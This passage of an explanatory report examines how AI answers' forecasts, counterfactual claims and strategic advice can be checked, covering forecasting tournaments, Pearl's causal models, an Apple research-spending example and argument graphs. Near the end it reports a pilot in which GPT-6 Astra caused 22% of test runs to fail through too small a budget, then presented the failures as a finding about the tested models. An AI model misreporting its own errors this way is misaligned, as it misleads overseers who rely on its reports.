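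Fact-checking datasets have a related problem, because evidence from after a claim may include a journalist's verdict on it. AVeriTeC, a 2023 collection of real claims with evidence from the web, was designed to avoid such "temporal leaks". Excluding later evidence makes sense when testing whether a checker could have judged a claim at the time it was made, but a prediction can only be resolved with later evidence. A checker for (b) therefore has to take evidence for the forecast from before 5 December 2026 and evidence for the outcome from after 25 September 2027.

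### AI forecasters and human experts in late 2026

Live tests avoid leaks because nobody knows the outcome when the forecasters answer. Metaculus has run several tournaments in which bots and a team of ten professional forecasters, the Pros, answer the same questions. The Pros' forecasts stay hidden so that bots can't copy them. In the spring tournament, both sides answered the same 99 questions, and Metaculus chose the bot team's ten members by their results on the other questions.

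For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is $100\ln(b/h)$, where $b$ and $h$ are the probabilities that the bots and the human Pros gave to what happened. A negative score means the Pros did better. The average scores in the table come from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The last column shows the probability that the bots would have given to the right answer, at each score, if the Pros had given it 70%.

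| Tournament | Bot team's average score | Bots' equivalent of the Pros' 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

The summer difference is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), but that doesn't prove the two sides were equal. In the spring, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so a modest advantage for either side was consistent with the data. The best individual humans still did slightly better than the best bots in the summer. Four Pros finished ahead of every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

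A second live test, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system came from Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. Half of the test's questions are generated by a program from data series such as share prices. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and often concern one-off events. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reported that in April superforecasters still led the nearest AI on the market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By July, Cassi's system ranked above them.

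The Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions for this comparison in 2024. Its *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* explains that the original human sample and the newest models have no questions in common, so the ranking depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays the same. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and has an interest in the answer, but the institute lists the same weakness among its own caveats and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. The Metaculus results therefore matter more, since humans and AI systems answered the same questions in the same weeks.

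Market prices are a harder standard than either group of experts. ForecastBench shows entrants the current price for market questions, so a system can do fairly well by repeating it. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard in August. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 had scored worse than the price they were given, and none was reliably better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compared the average forecast of several language models with a live market, on events equally new to all the models, and found that the models' Brier score was about twice the market's.

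A forecast can be less accurate than the market and still be useful. On 1,610 questions from busy markets, Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.126 and the market price 0.111 (lower is better), but a weighted mix of the two scored 0.106. The system had evidently found some information that traders had missed, so a supervisor would do best to look at both the forecast and the market price when a market exists. Most predictions in a model's answers have no market, but a forecast from one of the better AI systems is now about as good as an expert's.

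### From next quarter to 2040

Most of the questions behind these results resolve within months. Those in the spring tournament ran from January to May. A good record on them shows that a forecaster can find the relevant news, start from how often similar events have happened, and avoid overconfidence. That is a good reason to trust the forecaster's 0.9 on (b), a question of the same kind with a somewhat later date.

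A good score in a tournament of short-term questions is weaker support for a forecast about 2040. In its standard instructions, Metaculus tells its own bots to put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This is excellent advice for a three-month forecast but may be quite bad for a 14-year one, and a tournament of short-term questions would never reveal the difference.

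In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to estimate long-term risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They also answered shorter-term questions, 38 of which had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on these. Their short-term records therefore give no reason to prefer either group's long-term estimates where the two disagree.

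For AI systems the evidence is more indirect. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which accuracy fell steadily as questions moved further past the end of a model's training data, even when the model could look up newer articles. That result measures how out of date the model was rather than how far ahead it was forecasting. But a system forecasting 2040 today can't look up anything from the years between, so forecasting further ahead probably lowers accuracy too.

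Long-range forecasts also tend to involve small probabilities, which are hard to tell apart by checking outcomes. For another question in the Astral Codex Ten essay, two AI systems estimated the probability that the United States and China would agree a treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic monitoring of data centres. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and a competitor's gave 2.2%. Across 100 independent questions like this, the first forecast would imply one success and the second about two. The essay's author, who supports such a treaty, wasn't persuaded by either number and suspected that these systems aren't good at this kind of question. Neither system has a record on comparable questions that could show whether he is right.

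A checker can store nearer-term predictions along with the distant one. The forecast about colds depended partly on whether new treatments would get through late-stage clinical trials in time. A checker could use a public trial register to settle the prediction "A broad preventive treatment for colds will enter a Phase 3 trial by the end of 2031." If no such trial has started by then, the forecast's 7% probability should come down, nine years before the deadline and even if no one has started collecting data on how many colds people get.

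## Checking counterfactual claims

Claim (b) can be checked once Apple files its accounts for fiscal 2027, but no future filing will settle claim (c). Claim (c) is that Apple's operating income in fiscal 2025 would have been higher than $133,050 million if research spending had stayed at its 2023 level of $29,915 million. Apple actually spent $34,550 million, so its accounts don't record what it would have earned with the smaller budget.

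*Causal Inference in Statistics* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) describes the same problem on a smaller scale. A driver takes Sepulveda Boulevard home, spends an hour in heavy traffic and thinks, "I should have taken the freeway." The driver could time the freeway the next day or ask somebody else who used it, but traffic and driving habits differ, so the answer would only be approximate. An experiment that randomly assigned drivers to the two roads would give the average time for each, but not this driver's freeway time on an evening when Sepulveda took an hour. That hour is evidence about how long the freeway would have taken, since a brush fire might have slowed traffic on both roads.

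### Truth in the closest possible world

Even a complete list of facts may not settle whether a counterfactual is true. *A Theory of Conditionals* (Stalnaker, 1968) gives the example of the baseball player Willie Mays. Someone can know whether Mays played in the American League and whether he hit .400 without knowing whether he would have hit .400 if he had played there.

Stalnaker's theory starts from a test that the philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested. To judge a conditional, add its condition to what you believe, change your other beliefs only as far as consistency requires, and see whether the conclusion holds. Stalnaker turned this into a definition of truth by using *possible worlds*, which are complete ways things could have been. If $\alpha$ is the actual world, then

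$$A>B \text{ is true in } \alpha \quad\text{if and only if}\quad B \text{ is true in } f(A,\alpha),$$

where $A>B$ means "if A had been the case, B would have been" and $f(A,\alpha)$ is the world in which A is true and which otherwise differs least from $\alpha$.

David Lewis published a similar theory in 1973. Arregui (2025), in *Counterfactuals*, describes the two philosophers as arguably the most important influences on current linguistic research into such sentences. On Lewis's theory, the counterfactual is true if some world with both A and B is closer than every world with A but not B. He did not assume that there is a single closest world.

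The difference matters for (c). Apple's *2025 Form 10-K* (2025) attributes the year's growth in research spending mainly to staff and infrastructure. Apple could therefore have spent less by hiring fewer engineers or building less infrastructure. Suppose these two worlds are equally close to ours, and income is higher in only one of them. Claim (c) is then false on Lewis's theory, and so is the claim that income would *not* have been higher. On Stalnaker's theory, the context determines which of the two worlds counts, so a checker would have to establish which kind of cut the claim refers to.

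Both theories allow an extra condition to reverse a counterfactual. A match would light if somebody struck it, but not if somebody struck it after soaking it overnight. In a solver, adding a condition to a true ordinary implication never makes it false.

Changing a claim's grammar can also change whether it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) compares two sentences about the Kennedy assassination. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" must be true, given that somebody killed him. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would've" is true only if another killer was ready to act. A tool that splits text into separate claims would replace a doubtful claim with a true one if it simplified the second sentence into the first.

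The hard part is deciding which world is closest. Stalnaker chooses the world that differs least from ours, both in what happens and in why it happens, and he admits that this standard is vague. For (c), a world with lower research spending but Apple's actual sales keeps more of the filed figures unchanged than one where sales also fall. But if research helps produce sales, that world breaks a causal link that explains those figures.

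### Abduction, action and prediction

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a method that requires people to write the causal links down. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define a *structural causal model* by four parts:

- background variables $U$, which factors outside the model determine;
- variables $V$ inside the model;
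- a function for each variable in $V$, which calculates its value from other variables;
- a probability distribution over $U$.

Pearl, Glymour and Jewell illustrate the method with a student named Joe. In their model, time in an after-school programme ($X$) affects homework ($H$), and both affect the exam score ($Y$). All three are in standard deviations above the average:

$$H=0.5X+U_H,\qquad Y=0.7X+0.4H+U_Y.$$

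Joe has $X=0.5$, $H=1$ and $Y=1.5$. To find what he would have scored with $H=2$, the method takes three steps.

1. *Abduction* uses the evidence to work out the background variables. Here $U_Y=1.5-0.7\times0.5-0.4\times1=0.75$, so Joe did better than his study time alone would predict.
2. *Action* replaces the equation for $H$ with $H=2$ and leaves the rest of the model alone.
3. *Prediction* calculates the result, $Y=0.7\times0.5+0.4\times2+0.75=1.9$.

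Without the first step, the answer would be 1.15, the model's average for students with that much programme time and homework. This is lower than Joe's actual score, even though the counterfactual has him doing more homework. A counterfactual about Joe has to keep what can be inferred about him from his actual score.

*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) applies the distinction to models that generate video of traffic. A model given only the video from before a driver brakes can predict what might happen if the driver swerves. To show what would have happened on that occasion if the driver had swerved, it must also use the video from after the driver braked, so that the other cars move as they really did.

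### Claim (c) with and without lost sales

A solver can easily do the arithmetic for (c). It keeps the filed gross profit and selling costs for fiscal 2025 and replaces only the research figure. In millions of dollars,

$$29{,}915+27{,}601=57{,}516,\qquad 195{,}201-57{,}516=137{,}685.$$

Operating income rises by 4,635, the exact amount saved on research, and the solver confirms the claim. VeriFin would abstain because it could not find a research figure of 29,915 for fiscal 2025. Abstaining is justified because the calculation assumes that Apple would have had the same gross profit with a smaller research budget.

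No filing contains that premise. Apple states that its ability to compete "depends heavily" on a steady flow of competitive products, and lists research as one way to develop them. But the filing has no figure for the sales each dollar of research brings in.

A model with two equations shows how much depends on that missing figure. Let $R$ be research spending, $S$ sales and $I$ operating income:

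$$S=\beta R+U,\qquad I=gS-R-27{,}601.$$

Here $\beta$ is how many dollars each extra dollar of research adds to sales in the same year, and $U$ is everything else that affects sales. Gross profit per dollar of sales, $g$, is $195{,}201/416{,}161\approx0.469$.

Suppose $\beta$ is 3. The abduction step gives $U=416{,}161-3\times34{,}550=312{,}511$. The action step sets $R$ to 29,915. The prediction step gives sales of 402,256 and operating income of about 131,163, so (c) is now false. The table compares these results with those for two lower values of $\beta$.

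| Sales per dollar of research ($\beta$) | Sales, USD millions | Operating income, USD millions | Claim (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 416,161 | 137,685 | true |
| 1 | 411,526 | 135,511 | true |
| 3 | 402,256 | 131,163 | false |

The verdict changes when $\beta$ is about 2.13. At that point the smaller budget costs Apple $9.9 billion in sales, or 2.4% of the year's total, and the lost profit cancels the saving.

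A programmer might try to estimate $\beta$ from past accounts. Between fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2025, Apple's research spending rose by $4,635 million and its sales by $32,876 million, or about $7.10 for every extra dollar of research. With that value, operating income would have been only about $122 billion. But research was 8% of sales in each of the three years, as it would be if Apple set its research budget according to its sales. The figures fit both this explanation and the one in which research raises sales, and if sales determine the research budget, a research cut need not reduce sales.

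Claim (c) is probably true, because research often takes years to produce something a company can sell. Most of the damage from a smaller budget would therefore come after fiscal 2025, the only year (c) covers. But this argument comes from general knowledge, and the checker can't find it in the accounts. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, emphasises that all causal and counterfactual claims depend on assumptions. A checker could state the assumption here by reporting that "(c) holds if the cut would have reduced sales by less than 2.4%." A supervisor could then judge that assumption, which wouldn't be visible if the checker reported only "supported".

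### What the record would have to contain

Bareinboim and colleagues distinguish three levels of causal question, which they call seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing is about what goes with what, doing is about what happens if somebody intervenes, and imagining is about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. They prove that data from one level almost never determine the answers at a higher level, so adding more accounts of what happened would not solve the problem of checking a counterfactual claim.

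This applies even to experiments. Suppose that in a large randomised trial, half the patients who take a drug recover, and so do half of those who don't. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would otherwise have stayed ill and prevent the recovery of everyone who would otherwise have recovered. Both explanations predict the same trial results, but they have different implications for a patient who took the drug and stayed ill. Without the drug, she would still have been ill under the first explanation but would have recovered under the second.

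To check a counterfactual about a particular case, the record must include the mechanism that produced the outcome, or enough assumptions about that mechanism to narrow down the answer. Experiments can establish average effects, which are often enough to check a more modest claim. In the Apple example, a study of many companies might show how sales usually respond to research cuts, but it would have to account for companies often cutting research because they are already in trouble. Even then, Apple may not respond like the average company.

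Bareinboim and colleagues name Newtonian physics and molecular biology as fields in which scientists can sometimes establish the underlying mechanisms. Medicine has partial models of its mechanisms. *How Well Do LLMs Understand Drug Mechanisms?* (2025) uses graphs of how drugs act, which it describes as enhanced causal diagrams. An ordinary knowledge graph might store only that aspirin relieves pain, while a mechanism graph can add that aspirin blocks an enzyme, which reduces production of substances that contribute to pain. A checker could use those steps to reject an explanation that reverses cause and effect, but it would need measured effects to estimate how much pain a patient would have had.

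Counterfactual claims about rules made by people are also well suited to checking, because the rule itself determines the outcome. The park described earlier charges $50 for admission, or 75% of that in the low season. A solver can confirm that a visitor who paid $50 would have paid $37.50 in the low season, before any discounts or fees. It can also remove the Digital Omnibus amendment from the EU's rules and derive that the requirements for stand-alone high-risk AI systems would then have applied from 2 August 2026.

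### How well language models reason about counterfactuals

If the record lacks a mechanism, a checker might ask a language model to supply one or to judge the claim directly. Researchers have tested models with and without providing a causal structure.

#### With the causal structure given

*CounterBench* (2025) contains about 1,200 counterfactual questions with formal rules and some nonsense names, so that models can't rely on facts learned in training. Most models did about as well as random guessing, but a method that guided them through repeated reasoning and backtracking improved their results considerably.

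*Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tests the three steps with short computer programs. One function takes a number $x$ and a hidden whole number $r$ between 2 and 8. If $x$ is above 15, the function returns $x+r$ when $r$ is below 5 and $r\times x$ otherwise. If $x$ is 15 or less, it returns $r-x$. Suppose the function returned 23 for $x=20$. What would it have returned for $x=10$? Only $r=3$ gives 23 for $x=20$, so the answer is $3-10=-7$.

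For comparison, Vashishtha and colleagues also asked each question with the hidden number revealed, which removes the need for abduction. Accuracy was 25–40% lower when strong models of the time, such as o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, had to infer the number themselves. The models could run the code but often failed to work backwards from the observed result. Many earlier tests overestimated this ability because they gave models all the information.

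Small Qwen models trained to copy a stronger model's reasoning improved on familiar kinds of programs but got worse on new ones. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, raised accuracy on new kinds of programs to between 1.5 and 2 times its original level. It also improved results on word problems, even though the training used only code.

The models in both studies are old, and current ones probably do much better. Their weakness hardly matters when the mechanism is available as code, because a checker can try all seven values of $r$, keep those that produce the observed output, and run the function again with the new $x$. If several values fit, the checker can return every possible answer.

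#### Without a causal structure

Most counterfactuals in ordinary answers come without a program or a graph. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) divides counterfactual reasoning into four stages: finding the relevant variables, connecting them in a causal graph, identifying what changes, and inferring the outcome. In (c), if a model leaves out sales or the effect of research on sales, the error occurs in the first two stages, and correct arithmetic later can't fix it.

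*The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become widespread. These questions have no single right answer, so the study scored the explanations. GPT-5.4 turned each answer into a graph of causes and effects and judged what share of the causal links the answer's own text supported. It also scored the answer against a list of points that a good explanation should cover. The final score is the average of these two scores.

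GPT-5.5 scored highest of the six models at 64.6%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.1%. The lowest score was 52.0%. The judge belongs to the same family as GPT-5.5, which may have raised GPT-5.5's score, although the judge's final scores correlated well with human ones (0.83, compared with 0.94 between humans). All six models supported their causal links better on scientific and technical questions than on historical and social ones. The most common fault in answers scoring below 60% was a missing or unsupported causal step, which affected 49% to 70% of these answers, depending on the model. Some answers also drifted from the premise back towards the real world.

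Even a perfect score would not show that a counterfactual is true. Wang and colleagues state that their method measures coherence within an answer, not real-world causation. Suppose a model explains (c) by writing that lower research spending would have reduced costs, and that lower costs would have raised income. The text supports both links, so the first half of the score would be 100%. The second half could penalise the answer for ignoring sales, but only if somebody had put sales on the list.

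### Predictions with a condition

"If the tariff passes, prices will rise" starts as a prediction but can become a counterfactual. Stalnaker explains that the speaker has made a claim about the actual world if the condition comes true, and otherwise about a world that never came about. Once the government drops the tariff, the claim becomes "prices would have risen", which has all the difficulties of (c).

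The filters in some checkers accept conditional claims more readily than plain predictions, so how to handle a claim whose condition fails is a practical problem. A solver usually treats "if A, then B" as "not A, or B". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* explains that such a statement is false only when A is true and B is false. The table compares this rule with the usual practice in forecasting, which is to cancel a question when its condition fails.

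| What happens | Verdict from "not A, or B" | Verdict on a forecasting question |
|---|---|---|
| The tariff passes and prices rise | true | true |
| The tariff passes and prices don't rise | false | false |
| The tariff doesn't pass | true | void |

In the last row, the solver would also mark "if the tariff passes, prices will *fall*" as true. A model could collect any number of correct predictions by choosing conditions that never come true. The checker should therefore test the condition first and look at prices only if the tariff has passed. But if a conditional follows from the rules alone, like the earlier one in which Apple's two cost lines add up to more than $70 billion, a solver can confirm it whether or not the condition comes true.

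The condition in a counterfactual claim needs its own deadline and source, just as the outcome does. "The tariff passes" could mean a vote in one chamber, a signature or the first day importers pay it. A better version would name the tariff, the date by which it must take effect, and the price index and month used to check the outcome.

A prediction that prices will rise if a tariff takes effect is correct if both happen, but this doesn't show that the tariff raised prices, because they might have risen anyway. Stalnaker points out that a conditional can be true without any connection between its two parts, as when somebody expects the same outcome whether or not the condition is met. Saying that the tariff caused the rise means saying that prices would have risen less without it, which is a counterfactual claim.

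A forecaster can express the expected effect of a tariff as two probabilities, such as a 90% chance of a price rise with the tariff and 60% without it. Only the probability whose condition occurs can be scored. Over many such pairs, a checker can test whether the forecaster's probabilities are accurate for the conditions that occurred. If the forecaster mostly attaches predictions to unlikely conditions, few of them will be scored, so the checker should report the number of void predictions alongside the score.

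## Checking strategic judgments

Recommending one action over another involves two conditional predictions, one for each action. Claim (d), that Apple should buy AI technology rather than build it, implies that Apple will do better if it buys than if it builds. Once Apple has done one, the prediction about the other becomes a counterfactual. The advice also depends on which options the adviser considered and on what Apple wants.

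### The parts of a recommendation

The reply about Apple gives very little of the reasoning behind (d). The table fills it in with reasons that an adviser might give.

| Part | Example for claim (d) | What a record can do |
|---|---|---|
| Factual premise | Apple spent $34,550 million on research in fiscal 2025 | Confirm or contradict it |
| Causal assumption | An acquired team would produce a working assistant sooner than Apple's own engineers | Usually nothing, though past acquisitions may give an average effect |
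| Prediction for each option | If Apple buys, its assistant will match its rivals' by 2028; if it builds, it won't | Nothing yet; later, settle the prediction for the option Apple chose |
| List of options | Buy or build | Show that an option is missing, but seldom that the list is complete |
| Goal and trade-offs | Profit matters more than independence from suppliers | Confirm that Apple has stated a goal, but not how much of one goal to give up for another |

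If the research figure is wrong, (d) loses one of its reasons but could still be good advice. Even a correct figure doesn't by itself imply what Apple should do, because a solver can derive a "should" only from a premise that contains one, such as "Apple should choose the option with the highest expected profit". Given that premise and a number for everything else it needs, the solver can calculate which option Apple should choose.

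### One probability that reverses the advice

Suppose a carmaker has signed a contract to pay Apple $3,000 million for a voice assistant that passes a set test by the end of 2028, and nothing if it fails. Apple could buy a company that is developing one, whose owners have made a binding offer to sell for $1,000 million. Or it could build its own on a fixed budget of $600 million. A language model puts the chance of success at 70% if Apple buys and 50% if it builds, and advises buying. In millions of dollars, the expected profits are

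$$\text{buy: }0.7\times3{,}000-1{,}000=1{,}100,\qquad \text{build: }0.5\times3{,}000-600=900.$$

A checker can confirm the three amounts against the contract, the offer and the budget on file, and a solver can confirm the arithmetic. But if the chance of success after buying is 60%, buying is worth only $800 million and Apple should build. Every database check still passes, because none of the stored amounts has changed.

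A track record would rarely be long enough to settle the matter. A researcher would need the outcomes of about 140 comparable acquisitions to tell a true success rate of 70% from one of 60%, with a 5% risk of wrongly accepting the higher rate and a 20% risk of wrongly rejecting it.

A solver can still work out how much the advice depends on the two probabilities. Buying is better only if

$$p_{\text{buy}}-p_{\text{build}}>\frac{1{,}000-600}{3{,}000}\approx0.133,$$

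so the supervisor has to judge whether buying really raises the chance of success by more than 13 percentage points. That is a much narrower question than whether Apple should buy.

The choice also depends on the manager's goal. A failed purchase would lose Apple $1,000 million, and a failed in-house project would lose $600 million. A manager who wanted above all to limit the worst loss would therefore build, even with the model's original probabilities.

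### A better option that the answer leaves out

Now suppose that a third company offers Apple a $200 million licence for an assistant that has already passed the carmaker's test. With the licence, Apple would earn $2,800 million at almost no risk. The model's answer compares only buying and building. All its amounts match the record, and buying does have the higher expected profit of the two, but Apple would give up $1,700 million on average if it followed the advice.

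The licence offer might even be in the checker's database. The checker wouldn't find it, because it looks for entries that match the claims in the answer, and no claim mentions a licence.

A study of shopping advice, *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026), measures *coverage*, whether a suitable product is among a model's candidates, separately from *selection*, whether the model then picks it. (A checker's "coverage" is different: it is the share of claims that get a verdict.) A product catalogue can supply missing candidates, but it doesn't help when a model considers the right product and rejects it. When GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 compared their first recommendation with a product listed by a user community, with the sources hidden, they sometimes chose the community's product. Asking a model to compare its advice with an alternative is therefore an easy test, as long as somebody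 can supply the alternative.

Sometimes the options are fixed and fully listed, as on a ballot, so none can be overlooked. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) compares Gemini's advice to German voters with the recommendations of an expert model, and scores both by how well the party matches the voter's views. Gemini's advice would have improved the match for the average voter, but just over 12% of voters would have ended up with a worse one. When Gemini was wrong, it mostly recommended the wrong party within the right ideological bloc. The researchers could score the advice this way because they also fixed the goal. A voter who cares more about which parties could govern together would need a different score.

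Business strategy rarely comes with a fixed list or an agreed goal. Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, describes a study in which seven models chose between two answers to common business dilemmas, such as whether to automate jobs or use technology to assist the workers. Over 15,000 simulations, the models mostly favoured the same side whatever the company's circumstances. Levina, one of the researchers, attributes this to a bias towards fashionable management ideas in her summary, *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*. One strategy may suit most companies, so agreement alone doesn't prove the advice wrong.

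But if the advice stays the same when the facts change, those facts were probably not the reason for it, and confirming them reveals little about whether the advice is good. A supervisor can test this by changing one fact. If the owners in the voice-assistant example wanted $1,300 million, buying would be worth only $800 million, and if the model still recommended buying, its advice would not follow from its own figures.

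### Argument graphs

Splitting an answer into claims removes the reasoning that connects them, which an *argument graph* keeps. Each node is a statement, and each link records that one statement supports or attacks another. In the example, "Apple should buy" would be at the top, supported by "buying has the higher expected profit", which is supported by the three amounts and the two probabilities.

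An objection such as "The owners have withdrawn their offer" attacks a premise in the graph. "Apple's managers care most about limiting losses" doesn't dispute any premise, but it undermines the step from higher expected profit to "should buy". Researchers call this second kind of objection an *undercutter*.

A solver can then work out which arguments to accept. One standard method accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects whatever the accepted arguments attack, and repeats this with the remaining arguments until nothing changes. If the graph contained the undercutter and no reply to it, the solver would reject the argument for buying. If somebody added that Apple's board had set expected profit as the goal, the solver would reject the undercutter and accept the argument for buying again. The solver takes the statements as given, so it can't check whether the board set that goal.

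#### Which tool should check what

Language models can turn text into such graphs, and a second model usually reviews the result. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, propose *layered verification* instead. An ordinary program first checks the structure of every graph. A solver then tests whether the main claim survives the objections. A language model reviews only what the program and solver can't decide, such as whether the graph matches the text. Models debate the cases that remain uncertain, and people judge whatever the debate doesn't settle.

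In an October 2026 experiment, Bąba and Chudziak tested the case for the first layer. They took 112 short texts with argument graphs drawn by people, damaged the graphs in four ways, and showed each version three times to a reviewer, Gemini 3.7 Flash.

| Defect | Damaged graphs | Found in at least one of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| A required field is missing | 111 | 96% |
| Two items have the same identifier | 111 | 100% |
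| A link leads to an item that doesn't exist | 112 | 100% |
| Statements support each other in a circle | 70 | 97% |

The ordinary program found all 404 defects, as expected, since it tests for exactly these four faults. The undamaged graphs give a more useful comparison, because the program passed all 112 while the reviewer objected to 11. The reviewer also changed its verdict between identical requests on 6.2% of these graphs. It did worst on graphs with undercutters, where it sometimes treated a premise that blocks an argument as one that supports it.

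At that false-alarm rate, only about a third of the reviewer's objections would be correct if one graph in twenty were damaged. The reviewer took about 2.8 seconds per graph, while the program took about a millisecond. The graphs had only three to ten nodes, and a stronger model might raise fewer false alarms. Still, there is little reason to use any language model for a test that a few lines of code do perfectly. Bąba and Chudziak have not yet built the solver layer, so the benefit of the full arrangement is still a conjecture.

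They also found a type of error that neither tool could catch. The graphs had a field for the kind of reasoning in each argument, and the instructions asked for a term from a standard list. In 24 of 112 graphs that the model generated, at least one entry was not a real term. The program couldn't detect this because nobody had given it the list.

#### What a sound structure leaves open

The graph for "Apple should buy" would pass every structural test even though the licence is missing. If a designer added a required field for alternatives, the program could reject any recommendation that lists none, but it still couldn't detect that the best alternative was missing.

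Structure also cannot show whether 70% is a reasonable estimate. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) describes a program that flags any claim an author has marked as supported without giving a supporting statement, because such a claim is an assumption. This rule would flag the 70%. However, an adviser could clear the warning by adding "the company has talented engineers", which offers some support but is hardly a reason to choose 70% over 60%. The program only issues warnings and leaves the decision to a human reviewer, since its rules "can flag patterns but cannot adjudicate content".

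### Standards for intelligence analysts

Intelligence agencies have had to grade judgments whose outcomes nobody yet knows. In October 2002, an American intelligence estimate wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. According to the National Intelligence University, this failure and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress in 2004 to require agencies to evaluate the quality of their analysis.

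The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, sets the criteria in *Analytic Standards* (2015). Analysts must separate information from assumptions and judgments. They must state any assumption an argument depends on, explain what follows if it is wrong, name signs that would change their conclusion, and assess plausible alternatives. For the voice assistant, an analyst would have to write that the advice assumes a 70% chance of success after buying, that it would reverse if that chance fell below about 63%, and that the departure of the company's chief engineers would be a reason to reconsider.

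A reviewer can check all of this before Apple decides anything. Accuracy is a separate standard, and ODNI warns analysts not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong. A checker that rewarded only confirmed premises would encourage avoiding such judgments.

Critics find the standards too elementary to contribute much to good analysis. But according to the National Intelligence University (2024), supporters and many critics agree that the standards are a "necessary, if insufficient" condition for good analysis, and that they improve the weakest work more than the best. IARPA, the agencies' research funder, has a programme called REASON to automate part of this work. Its software is meant to work like a grammar checker, pointing out further evidence and weak reasoning in a draft as the analyst writes.

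### How well people and models grade advice

When checking a recommendation's structure and premises leaves much open, a supervisor might ask an expert to judge the recommendation as a whole. Research proposals offer the best test of such judgments, because a proposal recommends months of work on one idea and somebody can then carry it out.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers carry out research ideas, 24 from a language model and 19 from human experts. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on a randomly assigned idea, and reviewers who didn't know where the idea came from scored the results. The table shows the average effectiveness score out of 10.

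| Source of the idea | Score as a proposal | Score after the project |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Human expert | 4.83 | 4.78 |

Reviewers of the proposals had clearly preferred the model's ideas. After the experiments, the human ideas scored higher, but the lead is too small to be reliable with 43 projects. For most criteria, an idea's score before the project correlated only weakly with its score afterwards. Many reviewers had assumed that the method would work, and they noticed high computing costs and missing comparisons with other methods only when they saw the finished work. The ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model, and newer ones may propose better projects, but the reviewers' difficulty in judging a plan on paper doesn't depend on the model's age.

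Experts also disagree with one another. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), two experts who compared the same pair of research reports chose the same one 58% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. A model judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, though on only ten pairs.

Older model judges gave scores that were too high. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, collected 25,139 sets of ratings from scientists on AI-written hypotheses about puzzles from the scientists' own papers. None of the three model judges they tested correlated above 0.35 with the scientists on any criterion. The scientists scored weak ideas low, while the models put nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) likewise suggests that a model can match reviewers' average scores without reliably telling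 strong proposals from weak ones.

In *InsightPro* (2026), a newer judge, GPT-6 Astra, did better. Three experts scored 72 research ideas, and their scores correlated with one another at 0.57, while GPT-6 Astra's correlated with theirs at 0.59. Soundness, which matters most to someone deciding whether to follow advice, was the only criterion on which GPT-6 Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with one another. The experts also agreed least on soundness.

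A good grade shows only that a judgment did well on the criteria graders used. In *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (2026), five specialists graded each of 240 policy recommendations on criteria including relevance to the evidence, agreement with a human-written recommendation, and feasibility. A recommendation could do well on all three and still fail as policy. The agreement criterion could even penalise a model for finding a better option than the human did.

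Tests of whole projects show how correct facts can lead to a poor judgment. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded models on the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a budget of text, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A checker with access to the logs would have confirmed the 22%. The best models met 65% of the criteria on average, and did worse on open-ended tasks than on clearly defined ones. A November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the standard for employees.

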